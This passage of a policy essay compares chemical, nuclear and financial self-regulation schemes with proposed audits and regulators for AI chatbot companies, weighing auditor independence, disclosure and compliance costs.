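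King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could arguably meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

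King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They used emissions reports that federal law had required since 1987, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than this estimate, which let them compare members with non-members without penalising companies for being large or making products that inherently pollute more.

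Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell a careful company from a careless one.

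The evidence that members did worse is weak. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared each firm with its own record, and members may have appeared to pollute more at the start because they counted their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Later research is mixed, suggesting that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones but had fewer accidents.

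All these plants were also subject to the same pollution laws, so the study measured what a promise added to regulation, which was apparently little or nothing. It can't show how the industry would have behaved with promises alone. The study was possible only because the law required every large plant to publish its emissions. Chatbot companies have no such duty to report injuries, so nobody could repeat the study on them.

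### Why nuclear power did better

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

At that time INPO inspected each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, at a private meeting, its president told the chief executives of all 26 utilities every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

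INPO showed its strength at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors reported serious problems from 1984 on, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission to close the plant. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

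Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, and the radiation accident rate fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission thought INPO had helped, but nobody can say by how much. Every utility joined, so there were no non-members to compare, and government inspectors were also at work throughout.

Several features distinguish INPO from Responsible Care, and AI companies have only some of them.

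- INPO had few members, so everyone knew who was doing badly. AI has this too, since six companies signed the accord.
- A regulator stood behind it. INPO reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. No American agency has a comparable power over chatbots.
- A bad grade cost money. The industry's insurer looks at the grades when it sets premiums, and a utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover. The accord attaches no such price to a bad audit.
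- The utilities had little reason to fear one another. Government regulation limited competition between them, so they could lend each other inspectors. OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers examine an unreleased model for two weeks.
- One accident could ruin them all. AI developers share that risk if a model causes a catastrophe, but much less if a chatbot harms people one at a time in private.

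The last difference may matter most for users. King and Lenox observe that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can defend by changing public opinion as well as its members' conduct. Chatbot companies are in the same position, and each can treat a death as a rival's problem or dispute its cause.

INPO's success may not last. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, said it hoped to join. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and a former federal official told Camacho that such firms tend to see INPO as more red tape. The regulator's chair has defended plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture.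 But self-regulation works partly because of government oversight, so reducing that oversight may weaken it.

### Audits as a middle way

An independent audit lets a company design its own precautions while somebody else checks them. Responsible Care eventually tried this. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative answered criticism of the programme by pointing to a new management system and outside verification of security. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

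Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Certification may have had little effect because a certifier could confirm that a company had a system for managing pollution without checking whether it polluted less.

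Under both the accord and the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year. All the utilities fund INPO in proportion to the reactors they own. Its 2010 budget of $99 million came to nearly $1 million a reactor, so no plant could cripple its funding by objecting to a grade. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their work. Auditors who were assigned at random and paid from a central fund reported pollution more truthfully than those hired by the factories, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

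Auditors under the accord or the Illinois law could approve a well-run safety system that does little for users, as the chemical certifiers may have done. A more useful audit would measure results. The auditor could hold several hundred long conversations with the public version of the chatbot, playing people whose distress emerges slowly, and count how often it failed to detect the distress. Researchers already run such tests, so the main obstacle is the lack of agreement on what counts as a pass.

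INPO keeps its findings from the public, which seems to make plant staff more candid. It can keep them secret because executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator all learn the result and can act on it. The accord allows the same secrecy, but nobody outside the company receives the findings. Publication, as in Illinois, seems better suited to an industry with no equivalent of the nuclear regulator.

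Avani Desai, who criticised the accord for not defining independence, also says the hardest moment is when an auditor finds something serious and the developer presses for a narrower scope or softer wording. Desai wants outsiders to review the quality of auditors' work, and wants audit teams to include both technical specialists and people used to checking company controls. Desai's firm sells such assessments, which is a reason for a public body to write the standard rather than the auditing profession.

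### A private regulator with public backing

Some proposals would give self-regulation the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. They usually copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. An article in Lawfare argues that the AI industry already has part of such a body in the Frontier Model Forum. The forum has no legal authority or government oversight, and membership is voluntary. xAI doesn't belong to it.

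In the summer of 2026, Google proposed that companies submit frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. This would combine the flexibility of a pledge with the force of law, but only if the second stage took effect.

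The Cato Institute has warned about the power a self-regulatory body like FINRA would hold. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, and for most brokers expulsion means leaving the business. Federal control over FINRA has also grown, with the government moving from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room", though supporters of tougher rules might welcome that closer control.

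The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil drilling that the government adopted as regulations, while also lobbying for the industry. People in the industry told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which nearly every company could already meet. An AI body that both set standards and lobbied Congress would also be tempted to set standards that companies could already meet. Google's plan would also test for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, so even a strict version might do nothing for a user in crisis.

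### What regulation costs

Researchers writing in Lawfare interviewed 49 technology executives and policymakers. Most agreed that the present arrangements were inadequate, but they did not agree on what should replace them. The executives warned against rigid rules that treat every company alike.

There are grounds for concern about regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, rewrote it in 2026 and added separate rules for conversational services. A company that had prepared for the first version had to start again. Money spent on lawyers and paperwork can't be spent on testing, and fear of penalties can encourage the defensive replies that Kaveladze and colleagues criticise.

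Rules also become outdated. SB 53 identifies frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, so a later model that reaches the same ability with less could fall outside the law. Requirements to remind users every three hours to take a break suit one long conversation, but a lonely teenager may instead open the app 30 times a day. Broad duties, such as reasonable care, last longer but leave companies unsure what to do. A legislature can reduce the problem by letting a regulator update the details, as New York has done for incident reports.

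Disclosure laws may produce documents without changing behaviour, since a developer can comply with SB 53 by following a modest framework. The emissions reports that King and Lenox used were more useful because they contained comparable numbers for every plant. A similar law for chatbots might require each company to publish how often its safeguards fail on a common set of tests.

The burden is heaviest for small companies. If an annual audit cost $200,000, to take an illustrative figure, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with $1 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on the audit. Large developers might even welcome a rule that keeps such competitors out. The frontier laws address this by placing most duties on large companies. Chatbot laws can't simply do the same, because a child can come to harm on a small company's app as easily as on ChatGPT. One possible answer is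 to adapt INPO's method of charging by the reactor. Every chatbot company could pay into a common audit fund according to how many people use its product, so small companies would get the same inspection for much less.
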